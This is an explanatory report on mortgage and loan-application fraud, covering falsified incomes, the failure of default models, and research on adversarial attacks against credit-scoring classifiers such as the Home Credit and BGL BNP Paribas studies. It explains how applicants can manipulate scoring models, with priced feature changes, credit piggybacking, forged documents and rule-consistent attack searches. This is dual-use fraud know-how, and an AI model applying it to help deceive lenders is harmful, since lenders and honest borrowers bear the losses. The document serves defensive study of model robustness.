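The mortgage bank's data do not show who wrote down a false income. Brokers had a clear motive, since they gained from approval and lost little if the borrower defaulted. Herndon (2017), in *Liar's Loans, Mortgage Fraud, and the Great Recession*, describes loan officers who coached borrowers to misstate their finances or changed documents without telling them. Herndon also cites an FBI study in which 80% of fraud cases involved people inside the industry. Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida conclude instead that falsification was essentially the work of individual borrowers.

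The evidence is clearer for second mortgages, because whoever made the second loan had to know about it. In two thirds of the cases that Griffin and Maturana found, the same company had made both loans. Piskorski and colleagues compared one large subprime lender's files with what it told investors. The lender knew about the second mortgages, so someone left them out later. The false statements about occupancy were already in the lender's files, which points to the borrower or the broker.

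Yavas and Zhu (2024), in *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, found that more than 40% of second mortgages were missing from the records of loans that lenders had kept for themselves, so a wish to deceive investors cannot fully explain the misreporting. They trace it to the lenders, at an early stage. Investment banks added to the problem later. Many of them admitted in legal settlements that they had knowingly given investors false figures, according to UT News' *Lending Fraud Could Wreck Economy Again* (2020).

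Lenders' own employees sometimes manipulated the scoring system. Blackburn and Vermilyea quote a memo about loan officers trying to get Chase's automated underwriting software to approve applications with unverified income and assets. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* gives more systematic evidence from a lender that based its decisions on recorded data and rewarded loan officers for volume. When an application fell short of the cutoff, officers increasingly ran it through the system again until it passed. When the lender moved the cutoff, the repeated attempts shifted to applications that fell short of the new one. Applications with more attempts were more likely to end in default. Loan officers who change an entry and check the result are carrying out a black-box attack with almost unlimited free queries.

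### Did the misreporting cause the defaults?

A loan with a false income may fail because the borrower could not afford it, or because people who lie about their income are riskier in other ways. Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence on both. Among brokered loans with the same size and terms, one standard deviation more exaggeration was associated with a delinquency rate 1.4 percentage points higher. When they allowed the size and terms to vary, the increase was 4.0 points. Most of the 2.6-point difference comes from loan size, because a higher stated income let people borrow more.

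That part appears to result from the lie itself, since a truthful applicant would have received a smaller loan. The other 1.4 points may instead reflect differences between applicants who exaggerate and those who don't, or errors in the estimate of true income. The split is rough, because people who want an unusually large loan may be riskier to begin with.

Garmaise's result points more strongly to the kind of borrower as the explanation. Having a few hundred dollars more than a round number cannot by itself make someone 25 points more likely to fall behind, so the reported number must be a sign of something else about the person. A number can be such a sign even when nobody has lied. In *The Luxury of Rounding*, Hu and Kraft (2026) found that borrowers on a large online lending platform who asked for non-round amounts had worse repayment records. They argue that people short of money have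 more reason to work out exactly how much they need.

Elul, Payne and Tilson compared property investors who falsely claimed they would live in the house with similar investors who told the truth. This is a fairer comparison than one with genuine owner-occupiers, who have a home to lose. The loans of those who lied performed substantially worse, and their defaults were more often "strategic", meaning that the borrower could have paid but chose to stop. The lie may have earned them a cheaper or larger loan, but it does not explain why borrowers who could pay would stop.

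House prices make it harder to attribute the extra delinquency on low-documentation loans to overstated income. In a comment on an early draft of *Liar's Loan?*, Bocian and Ernst argued that the analysis should control for price changes in each metropolitan area. The published paper uses statewide price indices, although prices can move very differently within a state. It also shows that low-documentation loans were more popular in neighborhoods where prices had been rising quickly. If prices later fell further in those neighborhoods, the declines caused some of the extra delinquency.

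The evidence therefore supports both explanations, and the lender's best response depends on which one applies. If a borrower lied to get a larger loan, the lender would prevent much of the loss and keep the customer by checking the income and lending less. But if the lie is a sign that the borrower is a bad risk, they may default on a smaller loan too.

### Putting a total on the losses

Herndon estimates that investors in privately securitized mortgages lost about $500 billion to foreclosures between 2007 and 2012, including about $345 billion on loans with low or no documentation. To estimate how much of the $345 billion came from fraud, Herndon compared these loans with fully documented loans that had the same recorded risk. Herndon attributed the additional losses to fraud, which came to about $125 billion, or a quarter of all the foreclosure losses.

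The comparison depends on the fully documented loans being honest, so Herndon removed those from lenders that lawsuits had linked to heavy fraud. Leaving them in would have made the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, which is harder to fix. If people who chose low-documentation loans had less secure jobs, for example, their additional losses would count as fraud even if every figure on their applications was true. The $125 billion is best read as the loss that the recorded features failed to predict, only part of which came from manipulation by applicants.

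Piskorski and colleagues put the balance of misreported loans that investors could have forced banks to buy back at up to $160 billion. That figure is closer to exposure at default than to a loss. If misreporting raises the probability of default by 10 percentage points and the lender loses 60% of the balance on a default, the extra expected loss is $160 billion × 0.10 × 0.60, or $9.6 billion. The study's default rates cover only two years, so losses over the life of the loans would be higher.

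### A default model that stopped working

A scoring model can underpredict defaults even when every application is truthful. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information, which an outsider cannot verify. For example, a loan officer might learn in an interview that an applicant's job is at risk. Collecting soft information takes time, but it is worthwhile if the lender will bear the loss from a bad loan.

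In one theoretical model, securitization removes a lender's reason to pay for soft information about borrowers. The lender sees a borrower's hard information for free and can buy soft information at a cost c. Investors see only the hard information and the interest rate, so they pay the same for two loans that match on both. If investors paid as though the lender had screened out bad borrowers, the lender could make more money by approving everyone and selling the loans. Investors expect this and pay less, and the lender stops collecting soft information.

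Suppose two applicants each have a credit score of 620 and want to borrow 90% of a house's value. In 1998 the lender speaks to both and refuses the one who is about to lose a job. In 2006 it approves both. The recorded features have not changed, but the group of people who receive loans has become riskier, so a model trained on the 1998 borrowers will underestimate the probability of default.

To test this, Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to subprime mortgages made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders securitized fewer loans. The model used the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, the interest rate and the type of loan, with separate weights for low-documentation loans. They then used it to predict how many loans made from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years. Among loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model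 predicted. The gap grew to 14.7 points for 2005 loans and 25.5 points for 2006 loans.

An error of that size matters most near the cutoff. If the break-even PD is 16.7%, as it was for the earlier $10,000 loan, and every application has the 2004 error of 7.8 points, the lender would approve applicants with predicted PDs between 8.9% and 16.7% and lose money on them. The actual errors were larger for people with low credit scores and small down payments, so loans near the cutoff would probably have done even worse.

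Several results fit the explanation. Hard information, in the form of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios, explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. From 2003 onwards, the prediction errors were larger for low-documentation loans, where soft information matters most. When the economists used the same method to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before securitization had grown so much, the average error was close to zero.

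Falling house prices explain only part of the failure. National prices did not drop below their level of two years earlier until August 2007, too late to explain the errors for loans made in or before 2004. Rajan and colleagues also refitted the model each year with newer loans and added the later change in house prices, which a lender could not have known, but about half of the error remained.

None of this requires an applicant to lie, but the problem overlaps with lying because the economists' definition of soft information includes income that a borrower cannot document and signs that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house. A lender that stops asking about such things will also stop catching false answers. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), puts more weight on lenders' choice to approve loans that looked good on the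 measures investors saw, even when other information suggested a worse borrower. Adversarial training would do little about this, because it changes the features in past applications, not the kind of people the lender approves.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, question whether securitization is needed to explain why default models fail. They used millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016 and found that the models could be very inaccurate on loans from years outside their training data, even after 2008, when private securitization had almost disappeared. Machine-learning models had the same problem. They argue that the relationship between a lender's initial records and what later happens to a borrower's job or house changes with the economy. Training on loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little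 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

Their finding does not rule out the earlier explanation, which also accounts for where the errors were largest. But a lender whose borrowers default more often than predicted would need to check a sample of applications against outside records, as Piskorski and colleagues did, before concluding that applicants had manipulated the model.

### From unchecked figures to forged documents

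Ambrose and colleagues note that US mortgage rules adopted since the crisis require lenders to document income more thoroughly. A false income now usually needs a false document to support it, which makes the fraud harder to commit. Other checks have become lighter. In 2019 federal regulators raised the loan threshold for a full appraisal from $250,000 to $400,000. Kiefer and Mayock cite an estimate that this would exempt 72% of the mortgages covered by the rule, up from 56%. Lenders can value many of these houses with software, though, and a broker can't pressure software as easily as an appraiser who depends on the broker for work.

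Generative AI has lowered the cost of a false document again, because it can quickly produce a realistic pay stub or bank statement. How common these forgeries are is uncertain, since lenders can count only the ones they detect. Their effect on an applicant's decision is easier to calculate. The earlier applicant for a $10,000 loan means to repay it and values approval at about $1,500. If a forged document costs $500 and the lender catches 20% of forgeries, with no penalty beyond refusal, the expected utility of using one is 0.80 × $1,500 − $500, or $700. If the document costs almost nothing, this rises to about $1,200, and the lender would have to catch about 53% of forgeries to bring it back to $700.

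Cheap forgery is likely to add more applicants who exaggerate their income but hope to repay than applicants who never intend to repay, because paying $500 was never much of an obstacle for the second group. A lender can avoid relying on applicants' documents by getting income figures directly from the employer, the bank or the tax authorities, but it then has to decide which applicants to verify.

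## Putting dollar prices on an attack against a Home Credit model

Whether a forged document or any other change to a loan application is worth making depends on its price. Kireev and colleagues put a dollar price on each feature that an applicant to the lender Home Credit might change. They then attacked models trained on Home Credit's data, measured the attackers' profit, and trained new models to reduce it. Their method gives lenders a better way to describe an attacker than a limit on how far the altered application can be from the original. The dollar results are much weaker, because the average profit of $400,000 to $600,000 per attack is almost entirely the loan amount, and the loans were probably not in dollars.

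### Why the limit is in dollars

Distance limits are meant to keep changes invisible, an idea that means little for tabular data. Kireev and colleagues illustrate this with a fraud detector that uses only the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. Nobody can say whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is visible. A fraudster would care about what the change costs, not whether it is visible.

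A distance limit also treats every successful attack as equally valuable. In slides for a 2023 conference, Kireev and colleagues describe a fraudster who gets a $267 payment past a detector by changing the card type for $20, the email domain for $0.50 and the billing country for $14. The changes cost $34.50, so the fraudster gains $232.50. On a $28 payment, the same changes would lose the fraudster $6.50, although the distance is the same.

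Prices add up across features, so each extra change adds to the attacker's cost. A limit of 0.1 per feature, by contrast, lets an attacker change 20 features as freely as one. Prices can also depend on direction, so that raising a stated income costs more than lowering it.

### A fixed budget or a minimum profit

Let x be the honest application, x′ the changed one, and c(x, x′) the total price of the changes. A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget ε and looks for any x′ that meets two conditions:

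the model approves x′, and c(x, x′) ≤ ε

A utility-bounded attacker also considers what approval is worth. If g(x) is the gain and τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept (the margin), the conditions are:

the model approves x′, and g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

The second condition is the same as c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ, so this attacker's budget grows with the gain. Someone who wants a profit of at least $1,000 would spend up to $500 on an approval worth $1,500, and up to $9,000 on one worth $10,000. A cost-bounded attacker with $2,000 would spend up to $2,000 on either, and could lose money on the $1,500 approval.

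Kireev and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the gain. This is doubtful for loans, since the mortgage borrowers Jiang and colleagues studied used overstated incomes to get larger loans. Kireev and colleagues tested a gain the attacker could change only on card payments. Utility-bounded training still helped in that test, but models trained to be stricter were no longer consistently harder to attack.

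### Looking for the most effect per dollar

Finding the cheapest successful set of changes is hard because the number of combinations is enormous. Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search, which takes whichever single change looks best at each step. It ranks the changes by

(f(x_new) − f(x_now)) / c(x_now, x_new)

where f is the model's confidence in the outcome the attacker wants. The attacker makes the change with the largest gain in confidence per dollar, then recalculates, and stops when the model approves or the money runs out.

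Suppose an applicant with a predicted PD of 30% wants to get below a cutoff of 16.7%. The effects here are invented, and for simplicity they add up:

| Change | Price | Fall in predicted PD | Fall per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply on a different weekday | $0.10 | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| Add a phone number | $10 | 3 points | 0.3 points |
| Claim a different occupation | $100 | 8 points | 0.08 points |
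| Show a fake diploma | $1,000 | 14 points | 0.014 points |

The greedy attacker starts at the top. The first three changes bring the PD down to 18.8%, which isn't enough, so the attacker also buys the diploma, for a total of $1,110.10. The diploma alone would have brought the PD to 16% for $1,000.

The greedy search usually wastes little money. Kireev and colleagues compared it with a slower search that always finds the cheapest attack. The median greedy attack cost no more than the cheapest, but the average one cost 1.8 times as much because of a few outliers, some of which cost more than 100 times the minimum. The greedy search also succeeded more often, and at lower cost, than a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that the researchers had adapted to use prices.

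The attacker needs to see the model's score after every trial, and one attack can take thousands of trials. The results therefore apply to someone much better informed than an ordinary applicant.

### The price list

The Home Credit data come from a 2018 contest on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions. Kireev and colleagues used about 300,000 applications and 33 features, 28 of which they treated as changeable. They list prices for 26 of these. The other two are presumably credit scores from outside agencies, which they priced with a separate formula.

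| Assumed price | Features | What the price stands for |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 each | Five, including the weekday and hour of the application, the email entry and the type of contract | Almost no effort |
| $1 per $1 of increase | Income | A simple price for a numeric feature |
| $10 each | Four phone features | Buying a SIM card |
| $100 each | Thirteen, including car and home ownership, occupation, type of employer and whether addresses match | Temporary changes to official documents, such as putting a car in the applicant's name |
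| $1,000 each | Education, family status and having children | A forged document or a lasting change in status |
| $10,000 per step | Outside credit scores | Piggybacking |

Changing everything except income and the credit scores costs $4,340.50. The SIM card price came from darknet markets, but the researchers made up several of the larger figures as examples. They also treated the features as independent, so an applicant could claim any combination of them.

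Some of the prices look wrong for a loan. Changing the contract type costs $0.10, but it determines which product the borrower gets. An extra $10,000 of income costs $10,000, which is far too much if the lender doesn't check. According to NYC Data Science Academy's *Prediction of Credit Default Risk*, the contest's host said that applicants had declared their own incomes and that nobody had validated them. An applicant could therefore overstate income at almost no cost, as many American mortgage borrowers did in the 2000s.

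Overestimating an attacker's costs is worse for a lender than underestimating them. Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender needs only a lower bound on these costs, because a model that resists an attack at low prices also resists it at higher ones. If the lender assumes prices that are too high, it prepares for an attacker who can afford fewer changes than real applicants can.

### What a better credit score costs

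For the outside credit scores, Kireev and colleagues based the price on piggybacking. They assume that scores run from 0 to 1, that the cardholder has a perfect score of 1, and that one purchase moves the applicant's score x to the average of the two:

x′ = (x + 1) / 2

Each purchase therefore halves the gap between the applicant's score and 1. After n purchases,

1 − x′ = (1 − x) / 2ⁿ

Solving for n and multiplying by C, the price of one purchase, gives the cost of moving from x to x′:

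c(x, x′) = C × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

With C set at $10,000, raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000 because it halves the gap to a perfect score of 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.875 halves the gap twice and costs $20,000. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 also costs $10,000, but the improvement is only a fifth as large as the one from 0.5 to 0.75. No amount of money can raise the score to 1. The formula also allows fractions of a purchase, so moving from 0.5 to 0.6 costs about $3,200, although brokers sell only whole accounts.

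The researchers say the model is not fully realistic because they don't know how the agencies calculate their scores. American evidence suggests it exaggerates both the price and the effect. For someone in the middle of the scale, the formula gives a rise of 25 points out of 100 for $10,000, or $400 a point. Experian's prices and the average rise of 6.9 points in the Federal Reserve simulation imply roughly $43 to $290 a point. The comparison is rough because the scales differ and newer American scores give less weight to purchased accounts.

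The formula also gives all applicants with the same score the same rise, but in the Federal Reserve simulation the rise depended heavily on the rest of the applicant's record.

### What the attacks earned

Kireev and colleagues attacked boosted trees and TabNet, a neural network designed for tabular data. They also trained a logistic regression, the simplest and most familiar kind of scoring model, but left it out of the Home Credit results because it did no better than guessing.

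Successful cost-bounded attacks had an average utility of $400,000 to $600,000. The largest attack budget was $10,000, so the loan itself accounts for at least 97% of this, and doubling every price would hardly change it. The average also leaves out failed attacks, so a model that stopped 99 attacks in 100 could have the same average as one that stopped none. A lender needs to know the share of attacks that succeed to judge how vulnerable a model is.

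The attacks also had a fairly easy target, because the models change their decision at a score of one half. If the score is a probability of default, a lender making the earlier $10,000 loan would lose $2,400 on average by approving someone at that threshold, and would refuse anyone above 16.7%. An applicant who starts at 55% would have to buy many more changes to get down to 16.7% than to get below 50%.

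The bluntest defence is to remove every changeable feature, which leaves five. This model can't be fooled by any of the changes on the list, but it predicts poorly:

| Model of Home Credit loans | Accuracy | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 features, no defence | 0.680 | 17.9 points |
| Five unchangeable features | 0.556 | 5.5 points |
| Guessing | 0.501 | None |

Removing the features an applicant can change loses about 69% of the model's improvement over guessing. The loss depends heavily on which features remain. When Kireev and colleagues did the same to a detector of automated Twitter accounts, accuracy fell only from 0.775 to 0.773, and they saw no need for any other defence. On card payments, the loss was about 27%. The Home Credit list includes income, occupation and outside credit scores, which are much of what a lender would want to know. Features are also removed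 regardless of what they cost to change, from $0.10 for the hour of the application to thousands of dollars for a credit score.

Accuracy is a poor measure of the damage in either case, because it gives equal weight to approving a defaulter and refusing a good borrower. On the earlier $10,000 loan, the first mistake costs the lender $6,000 and the second costs it $1,200 in lost profit.

### Training against a fixed budget

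Adversarial training keeps the features but trains the model on manipulated applications to make it more robust. Each pass through the data needs new manipulated applications, and the greedy search takes 1 to 10 seconds to produce each one. For 300,000 applications, a single pass would take between 3.5 and 35 days, and Kireev and colleagues used 100 passes.

They therefore switched to a faster approximation for training. It allows impossible in-between values, such as a card that is half Visa and half MasterCard, so that PGD can work with smooth changes. When the total price exceeds the budget, the method moves the application back to the nearest point the attacker can afford. The approximation covers every real change within the budget, along with many that no applicant could make.

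Cost-bounded training assumes the same attack budget for every application. It worked well against attackers with fixed budgets, who profited only when they spent more than the assumed amount. But a model trained for a budget of $10 allowed an attacker with $1,000 to make large profits.

The same training gave little protection on Home Credit against attackers who compared cost with gain. In one case, with a training budget of $4,000, the attacker's average utility went up. One likely reason is that a fixed budget doesn't vary with the size of the loan, and an attacker pursuing a $1 million loan would readily spend more than $4,000.

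However, the average gain can rise even when the lender loses less in total. Suppose 20 attacks succeed against an undefended model, ten on loans of $100,000 and ten on loans of $900,000, for an average gain of $500,000. If a defence stops eight of the attacks on small loans, the average rises to about $767,000, but the total falls from $10 million to $9.2 million. Kireev and colleagues treat the higher utility as a sign that the defence backfired. They may be right, but a lender would need the total to know.

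### Training against a minimum profit

Utility-bounded training gives each application its own attack budget, equal to the gain minus the margin τ, or zero if the loan is too small to yield a profit of τ. Kireev and colleagues found that this training reduced both the attack's success rate and the attacker's utility. With a margin of $1 million, the success rate fell by 40%. Accuracy was unaffected according to one passage of the paper, but fell a little according to another.

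The price list may explain why accuracy held up. With a $1 million margin, training leaves every application for less than $1 million unchanged. The average loan under attack was around half that size, so training probably left most applications alone. Slightly above $1 million, manipulation is nearly unlimited. A $1.1 million loan gets a budget of $100,000, enough to change everything on the $4,340.50 list and still pay for several $10,000 steps on the credit scores. The model applies the same weights or trees to loans of every size, so what it learns from the large loans can also protect smaller ones.

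Smaller margins included more applications in the training and gave more protection against fixed-budget attackers. But models trained with margins below $500,000 did not completely stop attackers who wanted larger profits. Utility-bounded training also helped against fixed-budget attackers, whereas cost-bounded training did little against profit-seeking ones, so Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training for defenders who don't know which kind of attacker to expect.

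### Home Credit's loans and their currency

Home Credit is the lender's name, not a type of loan, though Kireev and colleagues describe the borrowers as "home-loan applicants". NYC Data Science Academy describes the lender as a consumer finance company that works in 10 countries and lends mainly to people without bank accounts. The dataset's description, in a copy hosted by the coding school 01Founders, lists the borrowers' earlier Home Credit loans as cash loans and credit for purchases in shops.

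*home credit default eda*, by smirkygraphs, shows that the application table contains 307,511 loans and 122 columns. In a copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and AI models, the loans range from 45,000 to 4.05 million, with no currency given. A linked table of credit bureau records has a currency column, according to an analysis by Bushman. The loan amounts are more likely to be in a local currency, or in units that the company altered before publishing the data, than in dollars. It is hard to believe that a company lending to people without bank accounts made no loan smaller than $45,000.

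If so, the researchers subtracted dollar prices from gains in some other unit. At an invented exchange rate of 50 units to the dollar, a loan of 500,000 units is worth $10,000. One step of piggybacking, priced at $10,000, would then cost as much as the whole loan instead of 2% of it.

### A borrower who means to repay

Kireev and colleagues set the gain equal to the full loan amount, which fits a borrower who never repays any of it. The earlier applicant for a $10,000 loan, who intends to repay, values approval at only $1,500, or 15% of the loan.

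The table shows the profit for both kinds of borrower at the researchers' prices, treating the 500,000 first as dollars and then as an amount in local currency worth $10,000. The first set of changes covers the nine features priced at $0.10 or $10 and costs $40.50. The second covers everything except income and credit scores and costs $4,340.50. The table's figures are rounded to the nearest $10 and assume that the changes succeed.

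| Loan and intention | Gain | Profit after the nine cheapest changes | Profit after the full $4,340.50 | Profit after one credit-score step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000, never repays | $500,000 | $499,960 | $495,660 | $490,000 |
| $500,000, means to repay | $75,000 | $74,960 | $70,660 | $65,000 |
| $10,000, never repays | $10,000 | $9,960 | $5,660 | $0 |
| $10,000, means to repay | $1,500 | $1,460 | −$2,840 | −$8,500 |

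The prices hardly matter for a $500,000 loan, whatever the borrower intends, but they determine which attacks make sense for a $10,000 loan. A borrower who means to repay the smaller loan can afford all the changes that cost $100 or less, which total $1,340.50, but the remaining $160 or so won't cover a $1,000 diploma. Whether this borrower is a threat depends mostly on how far changing the $100 features, such as occupation and housing, can move the model's prediction.

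Many borrowers fall between the two cases. Someone who intends to repay may still default, keep part of the money, and then face debt collectors and a damaged credit record. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected cost of being caught from the gain, but the Home Credit gain doesn't include this deduction.

The correction also matters for the defence, because a lender that kept the $1 million margin for $10,000 loans would give every application a training budget of zero and gain no protection. With a margin of zero, the budget is $10,000 if the lender prepares for applicants who never repay, and $1,500 if it prepares for applicants who intend to repay. The larger budget covers both groups, but it makes the model rely less on features that the second group could not afford to change.

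### Later work on the cost of an attack

Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it requires estimating the attacker's aims, prices and budget. Researchers have since tried several ways to address this limitation, most of which drop monetary prices.

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) object in *CaFA* that someone must price each feature by hand, which makes the method hard to use on new kinds of data. They replace prices with an automatic measure of effort that combines the number of features changed with the largest change, as a share of that feature's range. Their attack also follows rules about which values can occur together. They tested it on phishing websites, bank marketing and census incomes, but not on loans. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) later used the same attack to test other models.

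The automatic measure saves work, but it ignores how much each change would cost the applicant. Changing a phone number and forging a diploma each count as one changed feature. Ben-Tov and colleagues limited each numeric change to one thirtieth of the feature's range, which creates the same scaling problem seen with the Lending Club incomes. In the Hugging Face copy of the Home Credit table, this limit would let an applicant add about 450,000 to an income of 25,700.

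*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) cites the cost and utility model but measures its own attack by distance, giving more weight to features that influence the prediction more. Changing an influential feature therefore adds more to the distance, but it doesn't necessarily cost the applicant more. An income that the lender doesn't check may strongly affect the prediction and cost nothing to overstate. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, but that rate doesn't show how many of the attacks would have been worth paying for.

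Other work better specifies what applicants can change. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers can influence what they report themselves but can't freely edit credit bureau records. On Lending Club loans, the researchers first ran an ordinary attack and discarded the impossible applications, which left an average of 3.7 successes. The average rose to 2,832.3 when they built the data's rules and the limits on the attacker's control into the attack itself. They still set the attacker's budget as a distance, the same for every feature. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also uses a distance budget and lets the attacker change every feature.

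In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) gave explicit weights to changes to phishing websites and tested how much the weights matter. A change that takes up to a day counted as one unit, and one that takes weeks counted as four. With all the features available, the median evasion took two units against each of four types of model. Most of the changes involved just three features that are quick to change. Doubling the weights of the quick features doubled the median, but doubling the weights of the slow ones didn't change it.

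Allagan and colleagues also prove that if one change at the lowest price gets half of the detected websites past a model, the median cost of evasion can't be higher than that price. Switching to another type of model doesn't help if the same is true of it. The $10,000 price for piggybacking may therefore not matter much for Home Credit. If a $100 change of occupation is enough for most refused applicants, a lender gains nothing from knowing whether a better credit score costs $2,000 or $10,000. It should focus on pricing and checking the influential features that are cheap to change. Allagan and colleagues did not convert their units into dollars, which they call "an open empirical problem".

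A lender can also plan for prices it doesn't know. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) studies how to choose a decision rule when people's costs are uncertain, but its guarantees cover only a certain class of cost functions. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) adds that the defender's decisions can change those costs. In its experiments, a classifier that accounted for this was more accurate than one that didn't, because it made manipulation more expensive. For example, if Home Credit began calling employers, a false occupation would cost more than $100 because the applicant would also need someone to answer the call.

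## Attacking a Luxembourg bank's scoring system within its own data rules

Besides the price of changing an application, an attacker has to keep its entries consistent, because a lender can reject an application that contradicts itself. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) tested how much this protects a real lender. They attacked a system that BGL BNP Paribas, a Luxembourg bank where one of them worked, had built to approve overdrafts. The best standard attack changed the decision 80% of the time, but every altered request broke the bank's rules about which values can occur together. When the researchers built those rules into the attack, it succeeded for 8.45% of the refused requests they tried.

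### What the bank's model decides

When a payment would overdraw an account, the bank's payment software uses the model to assess whether to allow it. Approval is automatic, but if the model recommends refusal, an employee reviews the request and can overrule the recommendation. A customer who manipulates the model into approving a payment therefore also avoids human review.

The model is a random forest of 500 decision trees, each at most eight levels deep. It uses 46 features from about a dozen sources, including the customer's balance and history. The bank trained it on 275,000 past requests. On another 125,000 requests, it had an AUC of 0.88 and made the right decision 80% of the time.

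A request counts as bad if the customer did not repay on time. For refused requests, the bank used later transactions to judge whether the customer would have repaid. A late repayment isn't necessarily a loss, so a wrongly approved overdraft may cost the bank much less than the 60% of the balance assumed for the earlier $10,000 loan.

Ghamizi and colleagues let the attacker change 16 features and kept the other 30 fixed, including ratings that the bank assigns and figures that summarize a customer's past. A confidentiality agreement kept the researchers from naming the real features, so they illustrated the rules with stand-ins of similar complexity.

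### How one change forces others

Some rules limit a single feature. A risk rating, for example, might have to be a whole number from 1 to 10. Other rules link features: the debt ratio has to equal monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give a similar rule for Lending Club loans. The monthly payment I depends on the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

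I = L × R × (1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Here is an invented application for $10,000 at 14% a year, with two ways of altering it:

| Entry | Honest application | After a standard attack | After a consistent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $3,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Monthly payments on existing debts | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Debt ratio | 30% | 27% | 22.5% |
| Term | 36 months | 41 months | 60 months |
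| Monthly payment on the new loan | $342 | $300 | $233 |

The standard attack treats every entry as an independent number, so it makes three errors that a simple check would catch. Lending Club offered no 41-month loans, the payment over 41 months would be $308 instead of $300, and $900 is 22.5% of $4,000, not 27%. The last column contains the same lie about income, but its entries are consistent with one another. The lie also lowers the debt ratio further than the standard attack did, so the applicant improves two features by changing one answer.

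### Standard attacks on the overdraft model

Ghamizi and colleagues tried three existing attacks. One, designed for decision trees, changed the decision for 74.86% of requests. The other two need gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the forest and attacked that. Projected gradient descent (PGD) succeeded 17.30% of the time and CW2 80%. None of the altered requests satisfied the bank's rules.

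The researchers then modified the tree attack to leave fixed features unchanged, respect the limits on each feature and recalculate features that depend on others. The modified attack fooled the model for 25.85% of requests and satisfied the data rules for 0.20%, but never did both for the same request. Correcting an altered request to fit the rules tends to undo the changes that fooled the model, or to break another rule.

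### A search with four objectives

The researchers' own attack, CoEvA2, is a genetic algorithm that starts from a request the model correctly rejected and makes 40 versions of it with random values in the 16 changeable features. In each round, it compares versions in pairs, keeps the better of each pair, mixes the survivors to make new versions, and randomly alters some of those. After 10,000 rounds, it returns the versions that satisfy the rules.

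"Better" means a lower total on this formula:

fitness = 2 × f₁ + f₂ + 100 × f₃ + 1,000 × f₄

- f₁ is the model's predicted probability that the request is bad.
- f₂ is the distance between the altered request and the original.
- f₃ is 1 divided by the overdraft amount, so larger overdrafts score better.
- f₄ measures how far the request is from satisfying the rules.

The amount of credit is therefore one of the attack's objectives, and the researchers gave it 50 times the weight of fooling the model because the bank cared most about losing money. In the expected-loss formula, this attacker raises the exposure at default (EAD) as well as hiding the probability of default (PD). The attackers that Kireev and colleagues simulated on Home Credit loans could only hide the PD.

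The researchers tested what each objective contributed by running the search without some of them. The table gives the share of 4,000 starting requests for which the search found the result described in each column. The last column also requires an overdraft of more than 1,000 currency units, which the researchers treated as large enough to matter.

| Objectives used | Satisfies the rules | Fools the model | Does both | Does both, for more than 1,000 |
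|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| All except distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| All except amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| Rules only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |

When satisfying the rules was the search's only objective, it never produced a valid request. The original request already satisfies the rules, so other valid requests are most likely to be close to it, but without the distance objective the search moved away. Removing the amount objective made the attack slightly better at producing valid requests that fooled the model, but all of them were for small sums. This attack would look more dangerous if judged by the number of wrong decisions, even though the bank would lose less money to it.

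In the successful runs, the overdraft reached the system's maximum within about 200 rounds, or 8,000 scored versions of the request. A full run scores up to 400,000 versions, and attacking all 4,000 requests took about 24 days, or nearly nine minutes each. Like the Home Credit attack, the search needs the model's score after every trial, so the 8.45% is a better measure of the model's weakness than of how many customers could exploit it.

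### Retraining against the attack

Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the forest with 4,000 of the successful requests, labelled as requests to refuse. When they ran the same search on 4,000 new requests, it found no successes. A true success rate of even 0.1% would have produced four on average, so the retrained model does resist this attack.

The researchers do not report the retrained model's accuracy, so it is unknown whether retraining harmed decisions on honest requests. They suggest running the old and new models side by side. If the old model approves a request and the new one refuses it, the bank treats the request as suspicious. Otherwise, it follows the old model. This limits any harm to honest customers whose requests are flagged this way, but the researchers don't count them.

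A model that resists one attack may not resist a better one. In 2021 Simonetto and colleagues, from the same university group, replaced the weighted total with a search that has three separate goals: fooling the model, staying close to the original application, and satisfying the rules. Increasing the amount is no longer a goal. On Lending Club loans, the search succeeded for 97.48% of applications against a neural network and 41.51% against a random forest. Ordinary PGD again produced no valid applications that fooled the model. Against a model retrained on valid attacks, the search still succeeded 85.20% of the time.

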